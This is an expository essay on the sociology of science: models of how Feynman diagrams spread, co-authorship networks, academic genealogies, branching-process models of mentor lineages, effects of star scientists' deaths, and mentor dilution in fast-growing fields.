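Japan ranks highest. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute this to how Japanese physicists organised themselves when money was very short. They founded a national group for particle theory in 1948, with its own informal newsletter. The university system also expanded tenfold from 1949, which let young physicists take the method to new places. Soviet physicists lost informal contact with Americans just before the diagrams appeared, and adopted them at a comparable rate only after long face-to-face visits began in 1955.

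Japan's first place in the ranking is more trustworthy than the $R_0$ values themselves. Bettencourt and colleagues fitted three versions of their model, and Japan had the highest $R_0$ in all three, but its value was 17 in the simplest version, 105 in one with a learning stage and no sceptics, and 65 in the full one. The values for the United States were 7, 23 and 15, and those for the Soviet Union were 6, 56 and 25.

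The values are so uncertain mainly because $R_0$ depends on how long people keep using the diagrams, and six years of records can't distinguish ten years of use from forty. The researchers had to set limits in advance, including a maximum of forty years of use, and the best fit for the United States landed exactly on that maximum. Three other American values in the same fit were also close to their limits. If we keep the American averages in the table but reduce active use from 31 years to 10, $R_0$ falls from about 15 to about 4.

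The full model fits the American data better than the simplest one, with an average error of about 1.5 users per data point against 2.8, but this is to be expected because it has twelve adjustable numbers rather than seven. For the Soviet Union, adding sceptics did not improve the fit. The data were also not enough to determine whether users or sceptics would eventually win, so Bettencourt and colleagues considered only solutions in which the users did. The American estimate that more than half of those who met the diagrams adopted them at once also looks wrong, because Kaiser's evidence points to a long apprenticeship.

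Even a perfect fit would not show that mentors caused the spread. In the equations, adoption depends on the number of users. It would also depend on that number if people learned from journals, because more users publish more articles with diagrams, so the curve would look much the same. Personal teaching is an assumption of the model, and the evidence for it comes from Kaiser's archival work. The researchers also knew the history before they interpreted the estimates. A harder test would have been to fit the model to the first three years and predict the next three.

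The model is also a poor guide to what a founder adds, because it assumes that everyone mixes evenly and has the same influence. It gives Dyson no more weight than a first-year student and treats Landau as one sceptic among many. An average of five trainees per user could mean that everyone trains five, or that one user in ten trains fifty and the rest train nobody. In the second case, the spread depends on a few very active teachers, and an idea that starts with one randomly chosen user has a 90 percent chance of going no further.

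The equations also assume that a user can teach any number of learners. The help a learner gets depends on the share of users in the community, not on how many other learners need help. If the number of learners rises tenfold while the number of users and the size of the community stay the same, each user helps ten times as many people. Real teachers get tired, and teaching takes up their time, as it did for the laser inventor who lost a year to travel.

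### Separate groups join up

Another approach tracks who publishes together as a whole field forms. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, collected the publications of eight fields and linked any two people who had written a paper together. In the successful fields, the early researchers formed small, unconnected groups. As the fields grew, these groups joined into a single network that contained most of the authors.

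A few coauthor links can greatly increase the size of the largest connected group. Suppose a field has ten groups of five people, and everyone has written with everyone else in their own group but with no one outside it. There are 100 links, and the largest connected group holds 10 percent of the field. Nine more papers, each by two people from different groups, can connect all fifty people while adding only 9 percent more links.

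The number of links also grew faster than the number of authors, roughly following

$$\text{links} = A \times (\text{authors})^{\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, the average author has as many links in a large field as in a small one. If $\alpha$ is above 1, doubling the number of authors multiplies the links per author by $2^{\alpha-1}$. *General Critical Properties of the Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, a later paper by Bettencourt and Kaiser, added two much larger fields, nanotechnology and sustainability science, and estimated how many authors seven of the fields had when their groups merged.

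| Field | Exponent $\alpha$ | Extra links per author when the field doubles | Authors at the merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 1.38 | 30% | 121 |
| String theory | 1.36 | 28% | 79 |
| Nanotechnology | 1.36 | 28% | 5,605 |
| Sustainability science | 1.27 | 21% | 5,054 |
| Cosmic strings | 1.21 | 16% | 178 |
| Quantum computing | 1.21 | 16% | 171 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.17 | 13% | No estimate |
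| Scrapie and prions | 1.12 | 9% | 60 |
| H5N1 influenza | 1.05 | 4% | No estimate |
| Cold fusion | 0.99 | None | Never merged |

Cold fusion is the claim that atomic nuclei can fuse near room temperature in simple laboratory equipment. On this topic, 1,637 authors produced 871 publications, but they stayed in small, separate groups. Bettencourt and Kaiser think this was because nobody found a solid experimental or theoretical basis that the groups could share. Quantum computing supports their explanation. The field grew slightly for years but became denser only after 1994–95, when researchers gained a common framework.

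Cold fusion is the only failed field in either study, so it cannot establish that failed fields generally stay apart. A merger also doesn't prove that a field has made a breakthrough, since collections of papers and patents far too broad to be one field can merge in a similar way. Bettencourt and Kaiser conclude that a merger is probably necessary for a successful field but not sufficient. Some of the merging may also be an artefact of how they identified authors in the 2008 study. They used surname and first initial, so two people called J. Smith in different groups would count as one person connecting those groups.

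Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that postdoctoral researchers connect the groups, because they change institutions every few years and write papers at each one. Postdoctoral posts in biomedicine last about a third longer than those in physics, which would fit the lower exponents for prions and influenza. Bettencourt and Kaiser call the idea preliminary, and they did not track individual postdoctoral researchers between groups. Larger teams could also raise the exponents, since a paper with five authors creates ten links and a paper with two creates one. But team size can't be the whole explanation, because the fields with the highest exponents include theoretical physics, where teams are usually small.

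Thirty years of co-authorship data from physics education research, the study of how people learn physics, suggest that meetings and journals also matter. People in the field worked mostly alone at first, and they remained a loose collection of individuals and small groups until the mid-2000s, when the groups quite suddenly joined into one network. Joint papers had become more common at the time of the field's first dedicated conference, and established authors had begun to write less with outsiders and more with one another. The field was also growing and gaining its own journals, so the timing alone can't show which change mattered most, but it fits Frickel and Gross's argument that a new field needs places for people to meet.

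Co-authorship is only a rough measure of training. Most of the laser builders learned through visits and telephone calls, which a map of joint papers would miss, just as Collins's citation search missed six of his seven laboratories. Many joint papers are also written by equals who did not train each other. The measure is least accurate for mentors who, like Hutchinson, let their students publish alone.

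## Family trees of whole fields and what chance alone would produce

Joint papers miss much of the training in a field, but records of who supervised whom can capture it directly. Researchers can join these records into a family tree of the field and count how many members descend from each founder. In American field primatology, one line accounts for about 60 percent of researchers. Some lines would die out and others would grow large by chance even if all founders were equally good mentors. To judge a founder's influence from such a count, researchers need to know how much concentration to expect from chance alone.

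### What goes into a tree

A typical tree links mentors to students and gives a date for each person, usually the year of their doctorate. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022), for example, uses these dates to count how many others trained with the same mentor in the five years before and after a student graduated.

The links in these family trees can mean different things. *Computational Prosopography across a Millennium* (2026), which traces lineages back from winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, distinguishes doctoral advisers from teachers. It also notes that the Mathematics Genealogy Project, the largest source of such records for mathematicians, gets most of its information from visitors to its website.

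Even a correct record of a student's adviser may name someone who did little of the mentoring. Hart and Cossuth's *Meteorology / Atmos. Science Academic Family Tree* includes stories collected from the people in it. Reid Bryson's official adviser at Chicago was Carl-Gustaf Rossby, the leading meteorologist of his day. Bryson recalled that Rossby signed his thesis after looking at a few pages, and that another professor, Erwin Biel, got him through the oral examination. William Gray, who studied hurricanes, always considered Herbert Riehl his mentor, but finished his doctorate with Sverre Petterssen as adviser. When Gray arrived with the dissertation, Petterssen was packing his office to retire and refused to read it. These are anecdotes told for fun, so we can't tell how common such cases are.

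### Primatologists, meteorologists and mathematicians

Kelley and Sussman (2007), in *An Academic Genealogy on the History of American Field Primatologists*, traced the academic lineages of people who study monkeys, apes and lemurs in the wild. They drew on 112 survey responses, obituaries, a database of dissertations and conversations at conferences. By September 2005 they had 672 names in 19 lineages, including 538 field primatologists. Of those primatologists, 326 (60.6 percent) were linked to the line of Earnest Hooton, an anthropologist at Harvard, and his student Sherwood Washburn.

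Washburn supervised 17 field primatologists, which is not an unusual number. Robert Sussman, one of the two researchers who compiled the tree, supervised 21, and Washburn's student Phyllis Dolhinow supervised 19. But Washburn started early, so his students were ready to teach when the field began to grow. Only 13 people in the tree earned doctorates between 1955 and 1964, compared with 215 between 1995 and 2005.

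The 60.6 percent also includes people who were not Washburn's academic descendants. The charts of his line include Robert Hinde, a British zoologist who supervised Jane Goodall. Hinde seems to be there because his student Richard Wrangham supervised Harvard students jointly with members of Washburn's line. Theodore McCown was the main adviser of Paul Simonds, who trained 16 field primatologists, but Kelley and Sussman also connected Simonds to Washburn, the only other anthropologist on his doctoral committee. Leaving out Simonds and his 16 students would reduce the share to about 57 percent.

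*A Family Tree of Tropical Meteorology's Academic Community and its Proposed Expansion* (Hart and Cossuth, 2013) included everyone who called themselves a tropical meteorologist or whom a colleague identified as one. It recorded each person's highest degree, with its year, institution and supervisor. The published tree had 1,143 entries. *The Science of William M. Gray*, by Klotzbach, Chan and colleagues, credits Gray with more than 70 master's and doctoral students, equal to about 6 percent of that total. Physics Today's *Carl-Gustaf Rossby* claims that most active atmospheric scientists trace their lineage to Rossby, but gives no count to support this.

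The size of a family tree is a poor guide to the size of its field. Hart, Cossuth and Cham (2024) report in *Special Update on the Atmospheric Science / Meteorology Family Tree* that their tree grew from about 1,000 people in 2012 to over 6,200 in 2023 because they had extended it to the whole of meteorology. The count also depends on the starting date, since the March 2026 version has 6,454 entries, but 6,014 if it begins after 1800. Moving the start back also changes who counts as the founder.

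Mathematicians have the longest records. *The classical origin of modern mathematics* (Gargiulo, Caen and colleagues, 2016) analysed 186,505 people from the Mathematics Genealogy Project, going back to the fourteenth century, and divided them into 84 families. The 24 largest families contained 65 percent of the people. The largest began in 1415 with Sigismondo Policastro, a medical doctor. The second largest began with a Russian mathematician in the late nineteenth century and grew quickly because mathematicians in Russia trained many students.

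These numbers don't quite add up. Gargiulo and colleagues describe the 24 large families as those with more than 500 members. The other 60 can then hold at most 30,000 people, or 16 percent of the mathematicians, which leaves nearly a fifth in no family. The total is also hard to compare with the one for primatology, because Gargiulo and colleagues assigned people with two advisers to a single family, while Kelley and Sussman let lineages join.

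Plant ecologists have a more selective tree. Douglas Sprugel drew the original in 1980, with just over 60 people, to show how three schools, at Chicago, Ohio and Nebraska, had developed. The Ecological Society of America (ESA) now publishes an expanded version. According to ESA's *Pedagogical Genealogy and Microbiographies*, it covers the society's presidents and the winners of two of its awards, plus others who represent particular lineages. The compilers checked most adviser links by asking one of the two people or finding an acknowledgement in the dissertation. But prize-winners aren't a fair sample of the field. A school with a fifth of the researchers and half the prizes would fill about half of a tree built from prizes.

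In *Sprugel redux* (2010), White, Sprugel and colleagues extended the tree to more than 100 people and concluded that a tree was the wrong picture for plant ecology. They found no single trunk, and instead compared the field's history to a "braided stream" whose channels keep dividing and rejoining.

### Twenty equal founders

In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton and Henry Watson worked out how often surnames die out by chance. Their model, now called a Galton–Watson branching process, also works for mentors. Each scientist trains some number of successors who stay in the field, and each successor does the same. Everyone's number comes from the same distribution, so no founder in the model is better than any other.

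Let $p_k$ be the probability that a scientist trains exactly $k$ successors, and $q$ the probability that the scientist's line eventually dies out. A line with $k$ successors dies out only if all $k$ of their lines do, which has probability $q^k$. Averaging over $k$ gives

$$q = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} p_k\,q^k.$$

Suppose the average is 1.5 successors, so the field grows by half in each generation. If the numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the usual one for independent events that happen at a steady rate, the equation becomes

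$$q = e^{1.5(q-1)}.$$

The chance that a founder's line dies out is the smallest solution, $q \approx 0.42$, rather than the other solution, $q = 1$. Of 20 equally good founders, about 8 would leave no lasting line, even in a field that is growing fast. If people trained one successor or fewer on average, every line would eventually die out, except in the trivial case where everyone trains exactly one.

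The Poisson distribution probably understates how much mentors vary in the number of successors they train. Suppose instead that a scientist trains a first successor with probability 0.6, and after each successor trains another with the same probability or stops. The number of successors then follows a geometric distribution, which also has an average of 1.5 but includes more people who train nobody and more who train many. The probability that a line dies out is now $q = 1/1.5 = 2/3$, so about 13 of the 20 lines die out.

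Real trainee numbers are even more unequal. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* examines 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960, and finds that their trainee numbers fit a mixture of two geometric-type distributions. The researchers call the two groups "haves" and "have-nots", which average 9.8 and 0.47 students respectively. With those averages, about 11 percent of mathematicians would have to be "haves" for the overall average to be 1.5. The table shows how quickly lines would end in each case.

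| Distribution, all with average 1.5 | Founder has no successors | Line ended by second generation | By third | Eventually | Lines lost out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 22% | 31% | 36% | 42% | 8 |
| Geometric | 40% | 53% | 58% | 67% | 13 |
| "Haves" and "have-nots" | 62% | 78% | 84% | 92% | 18 |

The last row may include real differences between mentors, such as who got a university post, but the distribution of trainee numbers alone cannot separate luck from ability or opportunity. A geometric distribution arises if identical mentors toss the same weighted coin after each student to decide whether to train another. Exactly the same distribution arises if each mentor's number of trainees is Poisson and the underlying averages follow an exponential distribution across mentors.

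### How large a share can luck explain?

Luck also makes the surviving lines very unequal. In the geometric case, about 7 of the 20 lines survive. After many generations, the largest of the seven holds 37 percent of the field on average, and the two largest together hold 60 percent. A historian studying this field would probably look for something special about the founders of those two lines.

Even so, luck alone is a poor explanation for Washburn's 60.6 percent. In the same model, one of seven surviving lines would exceed 60 percent of the field only about 3 times in 100, and even less often if more lines survived.

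An early start makes such dominance easier to explain. The number of new doctorates in field primatology roughly doubled every decade from the 1960s on. At that rate, a line that begins twenty years before its rivals should end up about four times as large. If one of the seven lines has this advantage and survives, its chance of exceeding 60 percent rises to about 15 percent. Washburn may also have been an exceptional mentor, but the tree isn't good evidence for this, since an early start and a fair amount of luck could have produced much of the same pattern.

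A more direct test is whether prolific mentors have prolific students. The study of 7,259 mathematicians compared the real records with 1,000 random versions in which students swapped mentors but everyone kept their graduation date and number of students. Among the students of mentors who trained at least ten people, only those from early in the mentor's career were more prolific than expected. Students from the first third of the mentor's career trained 29 percent more people than expected, and students from the last third trained 31 percent fewer. Students of mentors who trained only one or two people exceeded expectations the most, by 37 percent. So the real tree is not purely random, but mentors did not produce large lines simply by handing down a habit of prolific mentoring. Ambitious students may also have sought out prolific mentors while those mentors were young.

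The branching model simplifies academic life in other ways. Wu, Venkatramanan and Chiu (2015), in *A Population Model for the Academic Ecosystem*, point out that mentors keep training students after their first students have begun to train others, that a newcomer may have several mentors, and that many people enter a field from outside. Among the 1.3 million computer science authors they studied, 91 percent of newcomers in 1960 published their first papers without an established co-author in the field, compared with only 22 percent in 2009. So in a young field, most people may not belong to any founder's line.

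Wu and colleagues also found that about half of new authors never published in the field after their first year. Many were probably visitors from other subjects rather than students, but departures like these are why the calculation counts only successors who stay. If half of all trainees leave, a mentor who trains three people has, on average, 1.5 successors.

### Missing people and extra mentors

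Gaps in the records tend to make large lineages seem a bigger share of a field than they are. Suppose a field has 200 people, half in ten lineages of ten and half in fifty pairs. Each person has a 20 percent chance of answering a survey, and any answer leads the researcher to that person's whole lineage. The survey will find 89 percent of the large lineages but only 36 percent of the pairs, so the large ones will appear to make up 71 percent of the field instead of half. Kelley and Sussman reduced this bias by also searching dissertations, but it is hard to remove completely.

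Individual links can also be wrong. Academic Tree's *Vilhelm Friman Koren Bjerknes* places Horace Byers between Rossby and Riehl, though other accounts describe Riehl as a student of Rossby. In the mathematics data, 0.32 percent of mentor and student pairs had impossible dates, and 6 percent of people had no date. A wrong link near the top of a tree can move hundreds of people to a different founder, while a few mistakes near the ends do little harm.

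People with two mentors cause a deeper problem. Suppose 5 percent of one generation trained with a particular founder, and everyone afterwards has two mentors chosen at random from the generation before. If a share $x$ of one generation descends from the founder, then the share in the next is

$$1-(1-x)^2.$$

Starting from 5 percent, the share of the field descended from a founder rises to 10, 19, 34 and 56 percent over the next four generations. Twenty founders could then each count more than half the field as descendants. To avoid this overlap, Gargiulo and colleagues cut one of the links whenever a student had two advisers. They had no record of which adviser was the main one, so they repeatedly cut links at random and used the results to find the cuts that least disturbed family membership. Each person therefore belongs to only one family, which may not be that of their most important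 mentor.

Trees also leave out influence that did not pass through doctoral students. Clarence Raymond Carpenter, whom Kelley and Sussman call the first true field primatologist, began his research in the 1930s. He has few descendants in their tree because he jointly advised just one doctoral student in it, but researchers kept working at two of his field sites and published at least 91 papers on the primates there over about 17 years. Alison Jolly, who had worked closely with Hutchinson at Yale, helped many students do fieldwork in Madagascar but never held a post that let her be anyone's main adviser. Kelley and Sussman acknowledge this weakness and say their tree is in many ways a tribute to Washburn.

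### Do descendants study the same things?

A founder could have thousands of academic descendants but little lasting influence on what they study. To test for such influence, Gargiulo and colleagues compared the subjects of mentors' and students' theses and found that students very often worked in the same branch of mathematics as their mentors. The longer a chain of mentors and students had stayed in one branch, the more likely the next student was to stay there too. The researchers suggest that long-standing schools attract students who continue the tradition.

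The probability could rise simply because some subjects keep more of their students than others. If there were two equally common kinds of subject, one in which 90 percent of students stay and another in which 50 percent do, regardless of what happened earlier in the chain, 70 percent of students would stay overall. But more of the chains that have already continued once would belong to the first kind, so 76 percent of them would continue again, and after two steps 81 percent would. The probability would rise even though no tradition was getting stronger. Gargiulo and colleagues found that the pattern varied a lot between subjects, so such differences may explain at least part of their result.

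They also conclude that families specialise by country and subject, because most of the less productive countries appear in only one to three families. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a country with three mathematicians in the database can't appear in more than three families, even if they are spread at random. Students also choose mentors who already work on what interests them, so they would resemble their mentors somewhat even if mentors had no influence.

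The evidence suggests that descent predicts a person's broad subject, at least over one generation, but less well over long periods. The largest family in mathematics began with a physician, and the grouping of branches of mathematics changed substantially in the 1930s and again in the 1970s, when computer science and statistics came together. Kelley and Sussman did find that Washburn's line stayed close to anthropology, and that members who left field primatology mostly turned to anatomy or human origins. But they proposed tracing particular ideas through the lineages as future work.

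Methods can cross between lineages more easily. In 1974 Jeanne Altmann, whose training included mathematics and who was not in Washburn's line, published a paper on how to sample animal behaviour systematically. By 2005 at least 1,340 publications had cited it, more than twice the number of field primatologists in the whole tree.

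## What happens to a field when a leading scientist dies

A leading scientist's sudden death helps researchers estimate how much that person shaped the field. A heart attack has little to do with how the scientist's field is doing, so if the field then changes in a way that similar fields don't, the leader's absence is the likely cause. A family tree of mentors and students can't show what American field primatology would have looked like without Washburn. Comparing fields that have a dominant leader with fields that don't is not much better, because ambitious scientists choose promising subjects, and a subject may already be fading when its leader retires or moves on.

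The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents eventually die. Studies of revolutionary ideas found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept them. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) later tested a version of Planck's claim on ordinary research in the life sciences.

### 452 deaths and 3,076 subfields

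The three economists began with 12,935 eminent life scientists in the United States, roughly the top 5 percent of the profession. They had unusually large grants, many citations or patents, major early prizes, or a seat in a national academy. Of these scientists, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants. Their deaths were premature only in the sense that they were still active. Their median age at death was 61, and the oldest was 91. At least 185 died suddenly and 229 after a long illness.

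To find each star's subfields, the economists used the software behind the "related articles" feature of PubMed, an index of medical research. It compares titles, abstracts and the subject keywords that professional indexers assign, and does not use citations or collaborations. The economists took every paper from the star's last five years that listed the star as last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. Each of these papers, with its related articles, counted as one subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a yeast geneticist who died in 2003, had twelve subfields. One consisted of a 1998 paper in *Science* on how yeast forms spores and its 72 related articles.

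The average subfield contained about 76 papers by the time the scientist died, so it was much smaller than a specialty such as phage genetics and closer to a single research problem.

For comparison, the economists looked for papers from the same journal and year by eminent scientists who were still alive. Matched papers had to have similar numbers of authors and citations, and the two stars had to be within five years of each other in age. Herskowitz's spore paper had ten matches, including one on hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The matching produced 31,142 comparison subfields, each assigned the date of death from its match as an imaginary one. Before those dates, publication had followed similar trends in the two sets.

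The effect of a death is the change in subfields that lost a star relative to the change in the comparison subfields:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{after}/\text{before (star died)}}{\text{after}/\text{before (star lived)}} - 1.$$

The comparison matters because activity in both sets of subfields peaked about two years before the real or imaginary death and then declined. Suppose a subfield falls from 10 papers a year to 7.6 after its star dies, while a matched one falls from 10 to 7. In a simple before-and-after count, the death would appear to have caused a 24 percent drop. Measured against the matched subfield, the effect is an increase of about 8.6 percent ($7.6/7 - 1$).

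### Collaborators publish less and others publish more

The study found the same 8.6 percent for people who had never published with the star. The table leaves out the star's own papers, and its 95 percent intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Output in the subfield | Change after the death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Papers by collaborators | −21% | −29% to −11% |
| Papers by non-collaborators | +9% | +3% to +15% |
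| All papers | +5% | −1% to +11% |
| Grants behind collaborators' papers | −23% | −34% to −11% |
| Grants behind non-collaborators' papers | +12% | +5% to +19% |

Before the scientist's death, collaborators wrote only about 11 of every 100 papers in the subfield. Afterward they wrote about a fifth fewer, a loss of about two papers, while non-collaborators added nearly eight, so the total rose slightly. Both changes grew over the following years.

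The evidence is weaker for sudden deaths, which are the better natural experiment because nobody can prepare for them. In their online appendix, Azoulay and colleagues report that papers by non-collaborators rose by about 14 percent after anticipated deaths but by less than 3 percent after sudden ones, with an interval from −7 to +13 percent. Chance could explain the gap between the two estimates, but the sudden deaths alone do not establish that more people enter a subfield when its star dies.

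After a star scientist died suddenly, the number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1 percent by citations rose by about 36 percent, and the number in the next 4 percent rose by about 28 percent. The figures were similar for anticipated deaths. However, such papers are rare. The average subfield had only 1.3 top papers by non-collaborators before its star died, so an increase of this size adds roughly one for every two subfields.

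### What the newcomers brought

The growth came mostly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield, rather than from the star's established competitors. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but used ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield increased by 14 percent, while the number that did cite it did not increase. The new papers also tended to cite more recent research.

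The changes that followed a leading scientist's death did not overturn the subfield. Azoulay and colleagues measured a paper's disruptiveness by whether later papers cited it without also citing the older work it built on. They found no increase in the most disruptive papers. In Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019), Azoulay describes the changes as probably what Kuhn called normal science, a gradual shift in consensus.

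*Beginner's Charm* (2025) reports that teams with more beginners tend to produce more disruptive work. This is only a correlation, and it concerns beginners, whereas most of the people who entered a star's subfield after the star's death already had careers in other subfields. Their total output did not rise when they moved, so their old subfields presumably lost some of the work that the star's subfield gained.

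### Did the stars keep people out?

Few of the stars held positions that would have let them exclude outsiders from journals or grants. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Leaving these people out of the analysis hardly changed the results.

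Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders held back because they did not want to challenge a famous scientist. To look for signs of this, they split the subfields at the median on several characteristics. The table shows the change in papers by non-collaborators. The last six rows cover only the more highly cited half of the stars.

| Characteristic | Below median | Above median |
|---|---|---|
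| Star's citations | +4% | +13% |
| Star's NIH funding | +1% | +18% |
| Star's share of the subfield's papers | +7% | +13% |
| Similarity of the subfield's papers | +22% | +7% |
| References to papers in the same subfield | +17% | +10% |
| Tendency of co-authors to work with one another | +14% | +7% |
| Editorials written by the star's collaborators | +16% | +9% |
| Collaborators on NIH panels | +14% | −8% |
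| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH grants | +19% | +9% |

More people entered a subfield when the star who died was more eminent, which fits the idea that they had been staying out while the star was alive. Fewer entered when the star left behind a close-knit group, or collaborators with influence over funding and publication. So the people around a leader may keep newcomers out after the leader dies, even if the leader never did so deliberately.

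All nine differences are in the direction the economists expected, but many are small enough to be due to chance. The largest, for NIH panels, depends on a small group of subfields, and its estimate is −8 percent, though the true figure could be anywhere from −23 to +11 percent. The economists also acknowledge that the comparisons show only correlations. A star's eminence and choice of collaborators are not random, even though the timing of a death may be close to random.

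The case for deterrence rests mostly on ruling out the alternative, since the researchers did not ask newcomers why they had stayed away. Counting editors and panel members also misses informal power, such as a star's ability to recommend rejecting a paper as an anonymous referee or to warn a student off a topic. Outsiders may also have stayed away for the less troubling reason that a large, well-funded laboratory would probably have solved the problem first. In very large fields, attention can stay on established work whoever is in charge, but that would affect both sets of subfields alike.

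Deliberate exclusion through formal posts looks like the least likely of these explanations. Deference is plausible and resembles the feeling among physicists that it was pretentious to reopen questions Bohr and Einstein had argued over.

Azoulay and colleagues found that after a star scientist died, outsiders entered a subfield slightly more if the star had trained more than two of the people in it, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had expected a large number of former trainees to make a subfield less open to outsiders, and the result does not support that idea. However, the study could identify trainees only if they later got a post at an American medical school or an NIH grant, and it did not check whether they still agreed with their mentor.

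### From stars to founders

These results suggest that founders can narrow a field without meaning to. A founder who welcomes disagreement and never rejects a rival's paper may still discourage people with different ideas by being very good at the subject. A founder's fairness is therefore not enough to show that the field is open. Better evidence would be whether people trained elsewhere work on its central problems and bring methods the founder does not use.

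In an early working paper, Azoulay and colleagues said that stars tend to "hold on to their exalted position a bit too long". They left this claim out of the published abstract, and some of their evidence doesn't fit it well. Most of the effect came from stars who died at 60 or younger, and the effect was larger where the star had been working with newer ideas than the rest of the subfield. Other evidence fits the claim better. Stars' most highly cited work tends to come earlier in their careers, and entry was greatest in subfields that had been losing momentum.

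These findings may not apply to the founders of new fields. In subfields where most of the papers were recent, the effect was about half as large as in less active ones, and not statistically significant. New fields are usually active. They also lack biomedicine's large supply of trained outsiders, which includes more than 200,000 faculty members in American medical schools and medical centres. When hardly anyone else works on a subject, a founder may attract far more people than he or she deters.

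Azoulay and colleagues point out that gatekeeping might help a new field by giving researchers shared assumptions and methods, which let them build on one another's results. The phage treaty did this, but it also led researchers to neglect lysogeny. A study of mature, well-funded subfields can't show when the harms of such an agreement begin to outweigh its benefits.

The results also don't directly measure a field's intellectual diversity. If ten outsiders arrive with the same fashionable technique, the subfield gains new people and new references but may be no more varied than before. The study counts the people a star trained but doesn't measure what they learned, so the arrival of outsiders after a star's death is not evidence of what the star taught.

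Ecology fits the same process in its timing, but the challenge came from within. The attack on MacArthur's competition theory began six years after he died, and Simberloff, who led it, came from MacArthur's own circle.

### What collaborators and students lose

A leading scientist's unexpected death also makes their collaborators less productive. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 such deaths and found that collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The loss depended more on whether collaborators shared the scientist's ideas than on whether they worked nearby.

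Si and Wang (2026) extend this work in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, using 63 unexpected deaths and 9,263 pairs of a dead scientist and a surviving co-author. They measure the intellectual distance within each pair by comparing the journals the two published in, treating journals as similar if they cite the same sources. Research quality fell significantly only for co-authors who had been intellectually close to the scientist who died. The number of papers fell for both the closest and the most distant co-authors, and least for those in between.

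Si and Wang suggest that close colleagues lose tacit knowledge, while distant ones lose a specialist they can't easily replace. Their data fit this explanation but do not test it directly. The study covers only co-authors, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the finding about outsiders.

Losing a leading scientist may harm students more than established colleagues. Waldinger found that the Nazi dismissals of mathematics professors badly damaged the careers of their doctoral students, and Times Higher Education adds that students of highly cited supervisors were the worst affected. Yet *Peer Effects in Science*, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics, finds no evidence that established scientists who stayed in Germany became less productive when they lost colleagues in their own department. According to an earlier version of the paper, established scientists did depend on good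 co-authors, and a department matters more to young researchers because they don't yet have a professional network outside it.

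## What happens to training when a field expands suddenly

If a field takes in people faster than it produces mentors, each mentor has to divide their time among more students. Newcomers can then lack experienced supervision even if no mentor leaves. This mentor dilution is a particular danger for a founding generation, because it may have only a handful of people who can teach and the field can double in size within a year.

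### Newcomers per mentor

Suppose a field grows by a fraction $g$ each year, nobody leaves, and a newcomer needs $T$ years before mentoring others. If the field has $N$ people now, it had $N/(1+g)^T$ people $T$ years ago. Those people are the potential mentors and everyone else is a newcomer, so the number of newcomers per potential mentor is

$$D = \frac{N - N/(1+g)^T}{N/(1+g)^T} = (1+g)^T - 1.$$

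With $T = 4$, $D$ is 0.46 when the field grows by 10 percent a year, 1.44 at 25 percent, and 15 when it doubles every year. A mentor with 15 newcomers can't give each of them even half a day a week.

Two things change the result a lot. People leave, and some entrants already know how to do research. If a share $d$ of the members leaves each year, whether experienced or not, and the field still grows at the rate $g$, it has to recruit replacements as well. Only $(1-d)^T$ of the older members remain, and

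$$D_{\text{exits}} = \left(\frac{1+g}{1-d}\right)^T - 1.$$

If instead nobody leaves but a share $x$ of the entrants can mentor on arrival, then

$$D_{\text{experienced}} = \frac{(1-x)D}{1+xD}.$$

| Growth per year | Nobody leaves | 10% leave each year | A fifth of entrants are experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46 | 1.23 | 0.34 |
| 25% | 1.44 | 2.72 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 15 | 23 | 3.0 |

Experienced entrants help most when growth is fastest. If a fifth of entrants can mentor, there are never more than four newcomers per mentor, however quickly the field expands. American science gained many such people after the Second World War, when the government brought over thousands of European scientists (Hagmann, 2023, *Physicists as reparations?*). But the four-to-one limit assumes that experience transfers fully to the new field. A physicist who moved into phage research could teach students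 how to analyse an experiment, but had to learn how to handle bacteria before teaching that.

The formula also counts everyone who could mentor, though many never do. If half of them take students and each can supervise three properly, the field can sustain a $D$ of at most 1.5. With $T = 4$ and no exits, that limits growth to about 26 percent a year.

Dilution depends on a field's growth rate, not its size. It takes $T$ years to build up fully after growth begins and, if no one leaves the field, disappears within $T$ years after growth stops.

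### American physics after 1945

The best historical evidence comes from American physics, and David Kaiser, who also traced the spread of Feynman diagrams, collected most of it. His *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012) includes figures from his earlier article "Cold War Requisitions". From 1890 to 1941, the number of physics doctorates that American universities awarded each year doubled about every thirteen years. From 1945 to 1951, it doubled every 1.7 years, faster than in any other field. The postwar rate somewhat exaggerates the growth, because the war had emptied the graduate schools and the number was unusually low in 1945.

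A second surge followed the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957. Officials, journalists and physicists kept repeating that the Soviet Union trained two to three times as many scientists and engineers a year as the United States. The ratio came from a careful report, but it covered engineering, agriculture and health, not science or mathematics. In physics, according to the same report, the United States led two to one. Congress nevertheless passed a law in 1958 that paid for about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year, when the country produced only 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined. The number of universities awarding physics doctorates rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970.

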